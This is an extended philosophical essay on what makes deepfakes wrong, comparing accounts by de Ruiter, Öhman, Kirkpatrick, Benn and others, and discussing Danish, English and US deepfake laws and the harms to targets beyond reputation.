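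Anyone who deliberately circulates something false and significant about a person violates this right, whether in words or pictures, and with or without machine learning. Story and Jenkins find deepfakes especially worrying because they have a high degree of "phenomenal immediacy". The more immediate a representation is, the harder it is to doubt, so a convincing video is a more serious violation than a written story with the same content. The difference is one of degree, and they suggest that an interactive, life-size simulation of a colleague, like those on the "Holodeck" in *Star Trek*, would be worse than any video.

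They also think the maker exploits the work of the performer whose body appears under the swapped face, but does not tamper with his social identity. He did perform the acts in the footage, so the video shows nothing false about him, and viewers seldom recognise a person from the neck down.

### Stills and moving faces

De Ruiter quotes several women whose faces other people had put into sexual deepfakes, from interviews the Huffington Post published in 2019. Kate compared the experience with Photoshop, saying that an edited picture is static and can be obviously unreal, but that when your own face reacts and moves there is "this panic that you have no control". Amy feared people might believe it was her. Tina said it felt "really weird and gross to see my face where it shouldn't be".

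These remarks support more than one account. Kate and Amy were worried about being believed, as Story and Jenkins would expect if a moving face is troubling because it is harder to doubt. Tina's disgust does not depend on anyone else's beliefs and fits de Ruiter's view better. But the evidence is thin, because the women were all talking about sexual videos, and it is hard to tell how much of their distress came from the movement and how much from the sexual content. Kate's comparison is also a little dated, because software can now produce stills with no visible flaws. If a flawless still distressed people much less than a video, that would suggest the movement itself matters, as de Ruiter's emphasis on the expressive face implies.

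### Five test cases

Suppose a well-known surgeon is portrayed in five ways. A forger publishes a diary in her name that is full of contempt for her patients. A rival starts a rumour that she operates drunk. Someone uses Photoshop to put her face on a still of a drunken party guest. A film about her life, with an actress in the lead, portrays her as cold and vain. Finally, she loses her voice to an illness and agrees to speak through a synthetic copy of it. The table shows which of these portrayals wrong her under each account.

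| Case | Digital self-representation | Persona plagiarism | Social identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged diary | No | Yes | Yes |
| False rumour | No | No | Yes |
| Photoshopped still | Yes, if realistic | Only if it extends to deeds | Yes |
| Unflattering film | No | No | Only if it passes off inventions as fact |
| Restored voice | No | No, if she chooses the words | No |

De Ruiter's right does not apply to the diary, because the forger used neither face nor voice. She can still say that the forger treated the surgeon as a mere means, but Kant's principle covers many wrongs, including most of those in the table, so it cannot be what makes deepfakes distinctive. The diary is a perfect example of persona plagiarism, better than most deepfakes, because it is a message with a supposed author. The persona plagiarism account therefore explains what the forger of the Zinoviev letter did to Zinoviev,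 but gives no reason to think that a video wrongs its target in a new way.

The rumour case separates false credit from tampering, because the rival speaks in his own name and so lies about the surgeon without presenting anything as hers. He still violates the right Story and Jenkins describe, but colleagues who repeat the rumour because they believe it do not. This seems right about rumours, but on their account a deepfake is then a particularly effective lie about somebody.

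The still is a difficult case for persona plagiarism. It contains no message, so the only thing it can falsely attribute to the surgeon is getting drunk. De Ruiter applies the idea to deeds as well as words, but if falsely attributing a deed is enough, it is difficult to exclude the rumour, which also attributes drunkenness to her. The natural reply is that the still shows her getting drunk, while the rumour only reports it. But that makes the use of her likeness essential, and the notion of plagiarism then explains little.

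The still is also a problem for de Ruiter, because the right she proposes is against the manipulation of digital data. The communards whose heads Appert pasted onto actors in 1871 had the same reason to object as the surgeon, and so did Cary Grant when *Esquire* put his head on a model's body. It would be arbitrary to deny that their rights were violated just because their portraits were on glass or paper. If de Ruiter drops the word "digital", her account explains very well what was wrong with Appert's pictures. But then the "distinct" wrong separates deepfakes from libel and forged letters, not from earlier composite photographs.

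The film gives the best evidence for De Ruiter's view. The surgeon may hate it, but viewers can see that an actress is playing her. If the producers replaced the actress's face with a digital copy of the surgeon's, left every scene and line unchanged, and told the audience what they had done, many people would think she had a further complaint. The audience would believe the same things about her as before, so the complaint can't be about false beliefs. De Ruiter can explain it by pointing to the face. Story and Jenkins could say that the new version is more vivid and will affect people's feelings about the surgeon even if they know it is fiction. That may be true, but she would probably object even if she had proof that it had no such effect.

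All the accounts permit the restored voice, though for different reasons. De Ruiter relies on the surgeon's consent, and the persona plagiarism account on the fact that the words are hers. One reason could hold without the other. If software guessed how she would finish a sentence and said it before she approved it, it would attribute words to her that she did not choose, in a voice she had agreed to. Agreeing to the use of a voice does not mean agreeing to everything said in it, so de Ruiter's account needs her consent to cover the words as well.

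### The dead

Dead people cannot object to a deepfake, so de Ruiter would ask their next of kin, who are in the best position to know what they would have wanted. A Dalí museum in Florida has a synthetic Salvador Dalí that offers to take selfies with visitors. The painter had no surviving relatives and left his estate to Spain, so the Dalí Foundation there authorised the use of his image. People can also settle the matter in advance, as the actor Robin Williams did with a clause in his will that bars commercial use of his voice and image until 25 years after his death.

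Story and Jenkins think that whether a deepfake wrongs a dead person depends on how long ago the person died. This fits a right that protects relationships, because someone who died last year still matters to a widow and friends in a way that the emperor Augustus does not. Researchers have tried to reconstruct Augustus's face with machine learning, and it would be strange to expect them to get permission from his heirs first. On the persona plagiarism account, the synthetic recording of Kennedy's undelivered speech is less objectionable than a forged Kennedy diary, since the speech was at least his own.

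### Denmark's likeness bill

Denmark is trying to turn a complaint of this kind into law. In June 2025 the government and several other parties agreed to amend the Copyright Act. Their agreement, published by the Danish Ministry of Culture, would add one protection against sharing realistic digital imitations of anyone's appearance or voice without consent, and another that would do the same for imitations of artists' performances.

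The government then notified the EU of a draft, which EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, expected to take effect in July 2026. The European Commission sent comments on 3 February (European Commission IP Helpdesk, *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes*, 2026) and asked Denmark to revise the draft, which it thought might breach EU rules (Preiss, *EU asks Denmark to revise deepfake draft law*, 2026). On 8 October 2026 the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced a bill in parliament, which she hoped would take effect at the New Year (B.T., *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer*, 2026).

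The *Draft act amending the Copyright Act* that went to the EU would protect appearance, voice, movements and other features that make a person recognisable, whether or not the person is famous. Someone who shared an imitation could infringe this protection without acting deliberately or for money. There would be no criminal penalty, but the person imitated could claim compensation and ask platforms to remove the material. The protection would last for 50 years after the year of death. The ministry justified this by citing survivors' feelings and the danger of misinformation, neither of which is a wrong to the dead person.

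Some of the ministry's reasons resemble de Ruiter's. It describes these features as parts of a person's identity, and it mentions integrity and self-esteem as well as reputation. But the rule applies only if people might confuse the imitation with a real recording of the person. It would not cover a digital portrait drawing, and it would not normally cover a realistic imitation that is clearly labelled as one. On de Ruiter's account, the target can still object to a labelled imitation, even though the label removes the deception.

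The draft is closer to Diakopoulos and Johnson's idea, because the problem largely disappears once viewers know where the imitation came from. The draft also lets people transfer by agreement the right to use an imitation of them, which fits Diakopoulos and Johnson's comparison with ownership. Story and Jenkins's right would fit the draft's ban on sharing, but it would also cover forged diaries, and it requires intent, which the draft does not.

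Critics have doubted that a face belongs in copyright law. The Commission questioned whether intellectual property law was the right tool for protecting personal characteristics. In the Danish parliament, the minister was asked in writing how a body of law that traditionally helps people license and share creative work was supposed to stop them from sharing (Folketinget, 2025). The question cited the law professor Bernt Hugenholtz's criticism of the plan. The ministry explained that the protection is closely related to that for performers, and that copyright already governs much of the material from which people make imitations. This is a reasonable point about drafting, but a face is still unlike a song, because a singer can sell a song and have nothing more to do with it, whereas people will go on recognising her by her face whatever she has signed.

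Danish criminal law already gives some protection to women shown in sexual deepfakes, even if the makers add a notice to qualify for the label exemption. It punishes people who share sexual material that improperly manipulates someone's appearance, or who produce it without justification, and the offence does not depend on anybody believing the material is real.

Satire is a harder case. The October bill would still allow it unless it amounts to misinformation that seriously endangers others, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). Somebody turned a photograph from Stampe's own profile into a video in which she seemed to say something. She told reporters that even if it said "satire" at the end, she found it a violation to see her own body and face, in a picture she had taken herself, made into something that was not her.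 She also worried that people might take it for her. De Ruiter's account supports her whole complaint, but under her own bill she might lose the case if the video was clearly satirical. Stampe accepts that the line will be difficult to draw and wants to leave it to the courts.

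## Is a deepfake wrong if nobody sees it or believes it?

Zenia Stampe thought that a deepfake of her would have been a violation even if its maker had labelled it as satire. Stampe had seen the video, but in 2020 the philosopher Carl Öhman described a deepfake that its target never hears of. In his example, A posts a video of themselves on social media. B knows that A would disapprove, but uses the video to make a pornographic deepfake with A's face. Öhman stipulates that A can never find out and that B cannot share the deepfake with anyone.

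Öhman thinks most people would still say that B does something wrong. They would not say so if B had merely had a sexual fantasy about A, yet the two cases are hard to tell apart. He calls this the pervert's dilemma, and it consists of three claims that cannot all be true:

1. Making a pornographic deepfake of someone without their consent is wrong.
2. Having a private sexual fantasy about someone without their consent is normally permissible.
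3. If the target can never find out and nobody can share the deepfake, there is no morally relevant difference between making it and having the fantasy.

The obvious objections to the third claim are weak. A deepfake may take more work than a fantasy, but an elaborate fantasy is no worse than a simple one, and software now does most of the work anyway. A deepfake is also a physical thing, stored on a disk, but that seems to matter mainly because other people could get hold of it, which Öhman has ruled out.

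Öhman admitted that he had no data on what most people think, but researchers have since collected some. *Violation of my body* (2024) reports a survey of 315 people in the United States about hypothetical deepfakes of themselves. They strongly opposed anyone making one without their consent, especially if it showed a sexual act, and opposed sharing even more strongly. In *It's still abuse*, Henry, Beard and Given (2026) gave short scenarios to 7,231 people in Australia, Britain and the United States. These respondents also condemned sexual deepfakes, but found those made only for personal use less unacceptable than those made to be distributed. So the first claim is popular. It is less clear that people would accept it in Öhman's exact case, because someone told that a video is for personal use may reasonably suspect that it will leak.

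### Öhman's answer

Öhman thinks the puzzle comes from describing the case too abstractly. Whether a hospital that has become a school is still the same building depends on whether someone needs directions or a doctor. Similarly, an act can look innocent when we consider only the individuals involved, but wrong when we consider the groups they belong to. He borrows an example from the philosopher John Corvino, in which a white fraternity at a university in the American South used to hire black students to pose as slaves at an annual ball. The students were willing and well paid, but most people on campus still thought the ball was wrong because of the history of slavery.

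Calling the two people A and B leaves out their sex, which Öhman thinks matters most. *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent* (Benn, 2025) cites a 2019 count by the security company Deeptrace in which 96% of deepfakes were pornographic and 99% of those used women's faces. Öhman argues that the practice as a whole helps reduce women to sexual objects, even though no single video makes a noticeable difference. Sexual fantasies are not a practice of this kind, since nearly everybody has them. *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power* (Mahr, 2026) similarly treats sexual deepfakes as mechanisms of gendered power, and places their central harm in making and circulating them without consent rather than in deceiving viewers.

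Öhman explains the intuition that B wrongs A without quite agreeing with it. He says that B's video, considered by itself, is no worse than a fantasy, and that people condemn it because they cannot stop thinking about the practice it belongs to. Benn points out that an argument about the degradation of women also gives A no special complaint. On that argument, a woman whose face B used is wronged only in the way any other woman is.

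Öhman's view also implies that the target's power matters. He compares a hidden deepfake of the actress Jennifer Lawrence with one of George W. Bush and finds the Bush video less objectionable, because society has no problem with the mockery of rich and powerful men. In *Deepfakes at Face Value*, the philosopher James Ravi Kirkpatrick (2026) imagines a rich, white, heterosexual Western man as the target and suspects that most people would think he had been wronged too. If so, gender oppression may explain why most sexual deepfakes are as bad as they are, but something else must make them wrong.

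Öhman could reply that people's reaction to the Bush video carries over from their reaction to the usual videos. That seems unlikely if they are reacting to the oppression of women, because Bush is a man and the video does not oppress women. It is more plausible if they are reacting to the danger of exposure, which a powerful man would also fear.

### Why private making may be permissible

Story and Jenkins call it worrisome to make a deepfake and watch it alone, but they conclude that this may not be inherently wrong. They defend a right against having one's social identity tampered with, and because tampering has to be intentional, someone who does this need not violate that right.

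The target of a private deepfake has two reasons to worry. First, the maker may start to treat the target differently, which would affect a relationship the target has an interest in managing. But a fantasy can have the same effect, so this is no reason to treat deepfakes as a special case. Second, almost no deepfake is as safe from being shared as Öhman's. A maker could work on a computer with no network connection, but ordinary apps probably have a share button.

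On this view, real private deepfakes are wrong because the maker imposes a risk on somebody who has not agreed to it, as a person does by leaving a loaded gun in a drawer. This fits the survey by Henry and colleagues, whose respondents were less troubled by personal use but did not think it innocent. In Öhman's own case there is no risk, so on this view A has no grounds for complaint.

### Bare wronging and the forged cheque

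Kirkpatrick thinks that B wrongs A even if there is no risk. He treats the case as a bare wronging, like the trespass by the neighbour with the spare key. He explains such wrongs using the philosopher David Owens's distinction between two kinds of interest. Non-normative interests do not depend on anybody's having rights. It is good for a person to be liked, for example, but people who dislike her do not normally wrong her. Normative interests are interests in controlling rights and duties themselves, such as an interest in being able to decide, by saying yes or no, whether a particular act will count as a wrong.

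Suppose a man gets a friend to promise never to photograph him. She secretly takes a picture, nobody ever finds out, and his life goes exactly as it would have otherwise. On Owens's account, it matters to people for its own sake that they can bind others by accepting their promises. The friend has broken an obligation that the man had the power to create and that only he could cancel, so she has wronged him without setting back any of his other interests. Trespass works the same way, since owners have an interest in having the authority to decide who comes in, as well as in keeping burglars out.

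Kirkpatrick argues that people have the same sort of interest in their face and voice, and calls this the Authority Interest View. He traces it to an interest in authorship, that is, in being the only source of the acts and performances attributed to oneself. Someone who doesn't care what other people think of her still has this interest. He derives from it a right against "algorithmic conscription", the use of a person's features as raw material for machine-generated performances she never gave. B violates that right as soon as he makes the video, even though A posted the original in public, because posting a video does not give people permission to do whatever they like with it.

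The argument depends heavily on an analogy with forgery. Suppose A owes B £50 and intends to pay. Before she can, B steals her chequebook, forges her signature on a cheque for £50 and cashes it. He has taken only what she owed him, but he has still wronged her, because it was up to her to make the payment. Kirkpatrick adds that B would have wronged her even if he had died before cashing the cheque, because the forgery itself usurps her authority.

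He then describes a deepfake that is accurate, like the cheque. A pornographic actor has performed in a film that is widely available with their consent. Someone hires a body double to re-enact a scene frame by frame and uses machine learning to give the double the actor's face. The result is indistinguishable from the original. It shows only what the actor has done and reveals only what is already public, so Story and Jenkins's right does not seem to apply. Kirkpatrick still thinks the maker has wronged the actor, who agreed to give one performance, by forging another. He distinguishes what a recording shows from its provenance, meaning where it came from and who produced it.

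In this example, the copy competes with a film from which the actor may earn money, and its viewers wrongly believe they are watching the actor at work. These ordinary complaints could account for much of the feeling that something is wrong. The feeling would probably be weaker if the maker had kept the copy private.

The cheque analogy has a similar problem. A forged cheque is dangerous until it is destroyed, because somebody could present it and move money. Nobody can ever present B's video to anyone. B is more like a man who practises A's signature on scrap paper and then burns the paper. He has copied, without permission, a mark that identifies her, but it would be odd to say that he had usurped her authority. If the video is different, it must be because of something about faces or sex that does not apply to signatures.

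B might wrong A by coming to see her as a sexual object. Kirkpatrick allows that this can be a wrong, though he denies that it harms her if the two never meet. He also imagines software that picks its targets by lottery from public photographs, so that B never knows whose face it used and perhaps never opens the file. If the video still wrongs that person, B's attitude to her cannot explain why. But in this case many people will start to doubt that it wrongs her.

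Kirkpatrick compares private deepfakes with the rape of an unconscious person who never finds out, which nearly everybody recognises as a grave wrong. People agree less about private deepfakes, which some regard as fantasy aided by technology. Kirkpatrick concedes that there is an "intuition stalemate" and presents his account as an explanation for those who already think private deepfakes are wrong, so Story and Jenkins do not have to accept it. Owens's theory shows how there could be a right against private deepfakes, but people might equally have an interest in being free to make what they like in private, and the theory does not settle which interest should take priority.

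### Likeness as property

Sturino (2023) argues in *Deepfake Technology and Individual Rights* that people own their likenesses as private property. Companies own fictional characters and pay large sums for them, so it would be strange if real people, who can suffer from how others use their faces, had a weaker claim to their own likenesses. On this view, making a deepfake of someone without their consent is a form of theft regardless of what it shows, because the wrong depends only on whether the person consented.

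Sturino counts this as an advantage over defamation, where people would have to argue about what damages a reputation. A deepfake of someone eating beef might be harmless in one community and scandalous in another. The right has limits, though. Newspapers may publish the face of a violent attacker on the run because the public interest is vital. If one identical twin agrees to appear in a deepfake, the other has no claim, even though the video looks just like them.

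Sturino leaves open whether private deepfakes are wrong on this account, saying that one could formulate the argument to give either answer. The comparison with theft suggests that they are wrong, since a thief who tells nobody is still a thief. But ownership is a bundle of separate rights, and the right to stop others from publishing an image does not automatically come with a right to stop them from making it. A Quebec court, for example, held that a photographer may take someone's picture in a public place without consent, but may not publish it.

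The theft is also unusual, because B takes A's likeness and A still has it. Kant noticed something similar about pirated books, whose authors keep their thoughts. An owner can complain about a copy if it costs her sales, or if she had the right to decide who could make one. In Öhman's case, A has lost no sales, so her complaint has to be about her authority over who copies her likeness. Kirkpatrick suggests that such authority gives property much of its value, and he regards the two accounts as complementary.

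### A painting, a caricature, a montage and a mimic

Views like these have to permit many uses of people's faces, such as showing a hairdresser a photograph of a stranger and asking for the same haircut. Kirkpatrick also wants to allow a hobbyist to paint a realistic portrait of a celebrity from a photograph, an animator to draw a rude caricature of a politician, and a person to fantasise over a yearbook picture. He says that the painter and the animator depict their subjects, while a deepfake simulates them.

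He draws this line in two ways, by how the image is made and by what it is presented as. A painter interprets the subject through her own eye and skill, whereas an algorithm processes data taken from the subject's face. A portrait is a statement about somebody, whereas a simulation is presented as that person's own performance. Deepfakes usually have both features, but other images can have one without the other, and realism doesn't always accompany them either.

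| Case | Built from recordings of the target | Looks or sounds real | Presented to others as the target's own act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil painting from a photograph | No, copied by eye | Sometimes | No |
| Drawn caricature | No | No | No |
| Appert's montages of the communards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Tom Waits imitator in the advertisement | No | Yes | Yes |
| Öhman's hidden deepfake | Yes | Yes | No |

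The caricature raises no difficulty if it is drawn by hand. But suppose the animator gives photographs of the politician to an image model and asks for a crude cartoon. The model processes data from the politician's face, so the animator has conscripted that face in Kirkpatrick's sense, though the result is presented only as a cartoon. It is hard to believe that the politician has a complaint about this cartoon but not about the hand-drawn one, which suggests that using an algorithm does not matter much by itself.

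The oil painting is a harder case. Öhman considers a man who makes highly realistic pornographic drawings of women he has seen during the day, then destroys the drawings. Öhman thinks this may be merely creepy, because men do not commonly use such drawings to oppress women, although in some other society they might. Kirkpatrick would have to say that the man does not conscript anybody, since he relies on his own skill. But if the drawings were as lifelike as photographs, many people who object to B's deepfake would object to them as well, even if the artist had trained for years to make them.

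The two ways of drawing the line give opposite answers for the mimic. Stephen Carter used only his own voice to imitate Tom Waits in the corn chip advertisement. He depicted Waits if we go by how the recording was made, but simulated him if we go by what it purported to be, since listeners thought Waits was singing. The advertisement clearly wronged Waits, so in that case the false attribution must be what counts. Kirkpatrick himself cites the court's decision as an example of people's control over commercial uses of their identity.

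But Carter would not have wronged anyone by singing like Waits alone in the shower. On Kirkpatrick's view, someone who used a clone of Waits's voice to make a song that nobody else heard would have wronged him. The only remaining difference is that the clone is made from recordings of Waits.

Benn's paper is mainly about that difference. She argues that an image can be of someone in two ways. It can resemble them enough for others to identify them, and it can have a material connection to them, as a photograph does because light from the person produced it. The critic Susan Sontag observed that a blurred photograph of Shakespeare would be more precious than a fine painted portrait, although it would tell people less about his looks. Resemblance without any connection is not enough to make an image of someone. In an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, an ant crawling over sand happens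 to trace Winston Churchill's face, but it has not made a picture of him.

Benn then asks whether editing a photograph breaks the connection, and finds no obvious point at which it does. Victorian studios routinely retouched portraits, and phone cameras now apply filters before any unfiltered picture exists. A pornographic photograph taken without consent does not become acceptable because somebody adds a filter. An edited picture is still of the person unless the changes are extreme, for instance if only a single pixel of the original survives.

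The same judgment therefore applies to older composites as to deepfakes. Suppose a man in 1925 cuts his neighbour's face out of a photograph of a church picnic, pastes it onto a nude postcard and keeps the result in a locked box. He has used a recording of her to make a scene she never agreed to be in. If B wrongs A, then this man wronged his neighbour in the same way. Kirkpatrick has little reason to reject this, since he also applies his view to secret filming and to sharing intimate pictures without permission, neither of which needs AI. He remarks that image violations are not new and that technology has made them easier. But then "algorithmic" is not an essential part of the right he defends. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of online communities that produce sexual fakes, also includes images made in Photoshop in its general definition, though it examines only those made with AI.

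Realism matters most obviously because it makes people believe things, and nobody in Öhman's case believes anything false, since B knows that he made the video. A defender of deepfakes' novelty could still point out that B's video looks like a film of A, while the neighbour's pasted face would have looked pasted. Perhaps a lifelike image makes it easier for B to feel that he has had A in his power. But then the wrong would depend on his attitude to her, which the lottery case was meant to rule out.

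### Does the content matter?

Sturino says explicitly that a deepfake's content makes no difference to whether it violates a person's right. Kirkpatrick says that sexual scripts add a kind of subordination, but his right against conscription applies to any performance. Suppose B makes a deepfake of A winning Wimbledon, watches it once and deletes it. If the sexual video wrongs A because B used A's face without authority, this one must wrong A too. Few people will feel that it wrongs A or is more than a little presumptuous.

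Räsänen (2026) argues in *OnlyFans and Deep Fake Porn* that people who accept online sex work cannot consistently judge pornographic deepfakes to be worse than other deepfakes. The argument has some force, because someone who sees nothing special about selling sexual images needs a reason to treat faking them differently from faking other images. But people can think that sex is perfectly respectable and still think that consent matters more in sex than elsewhere. For example, touching a stranger sexually without asking is an assault, which is far worse than patting them on the shoulder without asking.

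Benn builds her argument on this sort of difference. Consenting to sex is not the same as consenting to a picture of it. A couple secretly filmed in a rented flat, for example, may have consented to the sex but not to the recording. She notes that a relative can consent to surgery on behalf of an unconscious patient, but not to sex or to a pornographic image. When B adds sexual material to A's ordinary video, he turns it into pornography, and A's permission to look at the ordinary video does not extend to that. Other uses of a picture, such as advertising, may also require consent, but she does not claim that every use does, so the Wimbledon deepfake need not wrong anybody.

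This explains the hidden case better than a general right over one's likeness does, because it implies that the video is wrong without implying the same of many trivial ones. It still needs the premise that making a sexual image requires consent even if nobody else will see it. People who see B's deepfake as an aid to fantasy will not accept that. They will say that consent matters with hidden cameras because the camera reveals something, whereas a deepfake reveals nothing about A's body or life. Benn accepts that a deepfake need not invade privacy, and bases her argument on the image being of A.

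### What a label can put right

A label that successfully tells viewers a recording is a deepfake prevents deceit. It also prevents false attribution, because the maker no longer presents the recording as something the target did. A labelled video of Zelenskyy surrendering would not have attributed to him an order he never gave. Experiments can test whether labels reduce belief in practice, but even a perfect label would leave some complaints unresolved.

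Kirkpatrick thinks a watermark removes the deception but not the wrong. A forged signature is still a forgery if the bank spots it or the forger confesses. Likewise, the maker of a labelled deepfake has still used the target's face without authority. This view matches what many targets of sexual deepfakes say, and it explains why a notice reading "fake" would not comfort them. A private deepfake is in effect the limiting case of a labelled one, because its only viewer knows it is fake.

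The same reasoning causes trouble for satire. The caricature that Kirkpatrick permits is a crude drawing, whereas a clearly labelled deepfake of a prime minister singing about his broken promises would simulate him and so violate his right, however obvious the joke. Sturino at least makes an exception for the public interest, though it is unclear whether a joke could be vital to the public in the way that a picture of a dangerous fugitive is. Kirkpatrick says only that the violation makes a deepfake wrong "in part", so one could argue that the value of political criticism can outweigh it. His view needs some such argument, because otherwise it would let a satirist mock a politician in a drawing but not make the same joke with a deepfake.

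The comparison with forgery also works less well for labelled fakes. A signature with "not A's signature" written underneath is not forged. Similarly, a label seems to remove most of what is wrong with a deepfake of a politician's speech. But a labelled sexual deepfake is still objectionable because of what it does with a person's face, and we can see that without comparing it to forgery.

### Laws against publishing and laws against making

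Lawmakers have had to decide whether the law should act before anyone else sees a deepfake. The US Take It Down Act criminalizes publishing an intimate "digital forgery", or threatening to publish one in order to intimidate or extort. It does not criminalize merely making a forgery of an adult. Since May 2026 the Act has also required online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

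In England and Wales, sharing a faked intimate image without consent has been an offence since January 2024. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also made it an offence to intentionally make such an image, or ask someone else to make one, if the adult shown did not consent and the maker did not reasonably believe that they did. This offence came into force in February 2026. The prosecutor does not have to prove that anyone else saw the image or that it harmed the target.

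Öhman's B would therefore be committing an offence in England, although nobody could ever catch him. A government can ban an act because it tends to lead to harm, as it bans drunk driving even on empty roads, so the offence shouldn't be treated as official support for Kirkpatrick. Files leak, and it can be very difficult to prove who first shared one. Story and Jenkins, who doubt that private making is inherently wrong, could support the English offence on those grounds.

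Neither law depends on machine learning. The English offence applies to any image that appears to be, or to include, a photograph or film of the person, so a convincing handmade montage could qualify, while an oil painting or a caricature would not. Because it covers handmade images, the English offence is closer to Benn's account than to a right against algorithmic conscription, although it requires a realistic appearance and Benn's account does not.

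Both laws leave some doubt about whether they cover images labelled as fake. An American publisher might argue that the Act does not cover an image with a large watermark, because no reasonable viewer would think it authentic. An English defendant might argue that a watermarked image does not appear to be a photograph. If these offences are meant to protect people from being used, rather than viewers from being mistaken, courts have good reason to reject both arguments.

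The two laws would probably differ on the case of the actor whose scene somebody copied frame by frame. The American offence does not apply if the person shown had voluntarily exposed what is depicted in a public or commercial setting, as the actor had. In England, the outcome would depend on whether the actor had agreed to the making of this particular image.

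## What can a faked recording do to its target beyond damaging a reputation?

The victim in Öhman's puzzle never learns that the video exists, but people who complain about deepfakes know about the fake and have to live with it. Rini and Cohen describe three harms such a person can suffer apart from others thinking worse of them. In virtual domination, a deepfake turns its target into a puppet for whoever makes it. In illocutionary harm, it pushes the target into making a statement they never wanted to make. In panoptic gaslighting, many small fakes together make the target distrust their own memory.

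### Virtual domination

Neither the actresses in the first Reddit face swaps, such as Gal Gadot, nor the performers whose bodies the maker used had agreed to appear in scenes of simulated incest. Forum members then requested particular women in particular acts, including ex-girlfriends and acquaintances, as casually as people choose pizza toppings, in Rini and Cohen's comparison. An invented woman evidently would not have satisfied them, and Rini and Cohen take this to support an old feminist claim that, for some men, sexual domination is as much about power as about pleasure.

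Feminists have long disagreed about pornography. Critics such as Andrea Dworkin and Catharine MacKinnon argued that it presents women as objects for men's use, without wills of their own. Others replied that a performer can choose what she does, and that a film made with respect for her can express women's sexuality without shame. Rini and Cohen do not try to settle this dispute, but they point out that nobody can defend deepfake pornography with the second argument, because no woman in it has consented.

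They also think the composite figure is disturbing in itself. It has one woman's face and another's torso, and its apparent desires belong to neither woman. Its maker decides what it seems to want, as a novelist does with a character. Someone who generates a video from a prompt no longer needs a second woman's body but has more control over the figure, so the complaint about domination still applies.

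While a video stays hidden, as in Öhman's case, its maker seems to dominate only a picture. The woman goes about her day as before, and nobody can make her do anything. This seems less true once she knows about the video. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), a review of research on abuse images made with AI, notes that victims report humiliation, anxiety and a loss of control over their image even when the material is entirely synthetic. Their distress cannot come from the exposure of a real event, since there was none. Kate similarly told the Huffington Post about the panic of having no control over her own moving face.

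People made fake sexual images of women before machine learning. *My body is not your Porn* (2026), a history of digital sexual violence in South Korea, describes earlier abusers who made them by hand in Photoshop. By contrast, a Telegram room with more than 220,000 participants had a bot that could return a sexual image within five to seven seconds of someone uploading a woman's photograph. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. The survey could count only people who knew or suspected this, so it does not show how many more were targeted without knowing.

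The customers of such a bot know that the images are fake because they ordered them, so domination doesn't require anyone to be fooled. Rini and Cohen's examples suggest that it does require a recognisable likeness. A rumour that an actress slept with her director makes a false claim about her, but it does not put her at anyone's command. A pornographic story about her, written to a client's instructions, is harder to distinguish from a deepfake, because in it a named woman also does whatever the client wants. Rini and Cohen do not explain why a video dominates her more than the story does. De Ruiter's view that people identify a person with her face would give them an answer.

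### Being made to answer

According to an American political legend, which Rini and Cohen think is almost certainly untrue, Lyndon Johnson was losing a congressional race in Texas when he told an aide to spread a rumour that his opponent had sex with pigs. When the aide objected that nobody would believe it, Johnson said he knew that but wanted to make his opponent deny it. The most plausible source Rini and Cohen found is Joseph Califano, who worked for Johnson in the 1960s. In his version, Johnson was the young staffer who protested, his mentor Richard Kleberg gave the order, and the animal was a sheep.

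They then imagine the same trick with a deepfake. The video spreads, and most people realise it is probably fake but laugh anyway. The politician ignores it until journalists start hinting at it in interviews and his opponents' supporters come to his rallies dressed as pigs. Finally he calls a press conference and denies it on live television. Rini and Cohen hold that this harms him even if everybody believes him at once, because he had to make the denial.

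Illocutionary harm, named after the philosophers' adjective for speech acts, occurs when others illegitimately force someone to perform an unwanted speech act. This can happen without a recording, as when the Chinese Communist Party under Mao made its members write confessions of their complicity in capitalism.

Rini and Cohen take the idea from the philosopher Rachel McKinney's work on "extracted speech". Her main example is an innocent suspect who confesses under psychological pressure. The confession can wrong the suspect by licensing further wrongs, such as a conviction. But McKinney thinks the interrogators have wronged the suspect even if no conviction follows, because they overrode the suspect's ability to speak voluntarily. Rini and Cohen conclude that compelled speech injures people specifically as speakers, and that this injury is more than distress or a damaged reputation.

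A fake that people believe can also seem to justify further wrongs. Rini and Cohen's main example is the clipped Jakarta speech. Many people thought its apparent attack on the Koran justified jailing the governor, widely known as Ahok. The university lecturer who edited the video also went to prison, on hate-crime charges. In another example, a US anti-abortion group secretly recorded a meeting with a Planned Parenthood representative in 2015 and edited the recording so that she seemed to admit that the organisation profited from selling fetal tissue. Several states cut Planned Parenthood's funding.

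Nobody extracted speech from Ahok, though, because he never performed the act the clip attributed to him. Rini and Cohen admit this in a footnote and suggest calling such cases "imposter speech". His case shows how badly a cheap fake can hurt someone, but the main wrong in it is false attribution, as with the Zinoviev letter, followed by a punishment. Tom Waits's case is a better example of illocutionary harm from before deepfakes, since he spent days phoning friends to say he was not the singer in the corn chip advertisement.

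Debunking does not remove this harm, because the target usually has to do it. It may also fail. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a deepfake in which a fictional local official admitted taking a bribe. They warned some viewers beforehand that the video was a deepfake. Of the 52 viewers in their first experiment who got this warning and agreed that the video was fake, 28 still judged the man guilty because of what he said in it. In a comparison group that watched a version with the confession drowned out by noise, only 12 of 100 did so. Two further experiments gave similar results.

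The official was fictional, and viewers had little besides the video to go on, so some may have treated the confession as part of the researchers' story. Clark and Lewandowsky say they cannot rule out this kind of explanation. If the effect does carry over to real people, one denial won't be enough for a target, since some of those who accept it will still think the accusation is true.

The harm can also arise when the fake shows something true about its target. In 2001 a tabloid published genuine photographs of the actress Portia de Rossi with her girlfriend. De Rossi was determined never to deny that she was a lesbian, but she was not ready to talk about it, and for several years she avoided the subject with reporters. Respectable publications left it alone. Rini and Cohen imagine that somebody had instead released a deepfake of her announcing that she was a proud lesbian. Newspapers would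 have reported the announcement unless she disowned it, so she would have had to confirm or deny the rumour. A careful newspaper would now check such a video with her before publishing, but it would then be asking her the same question.

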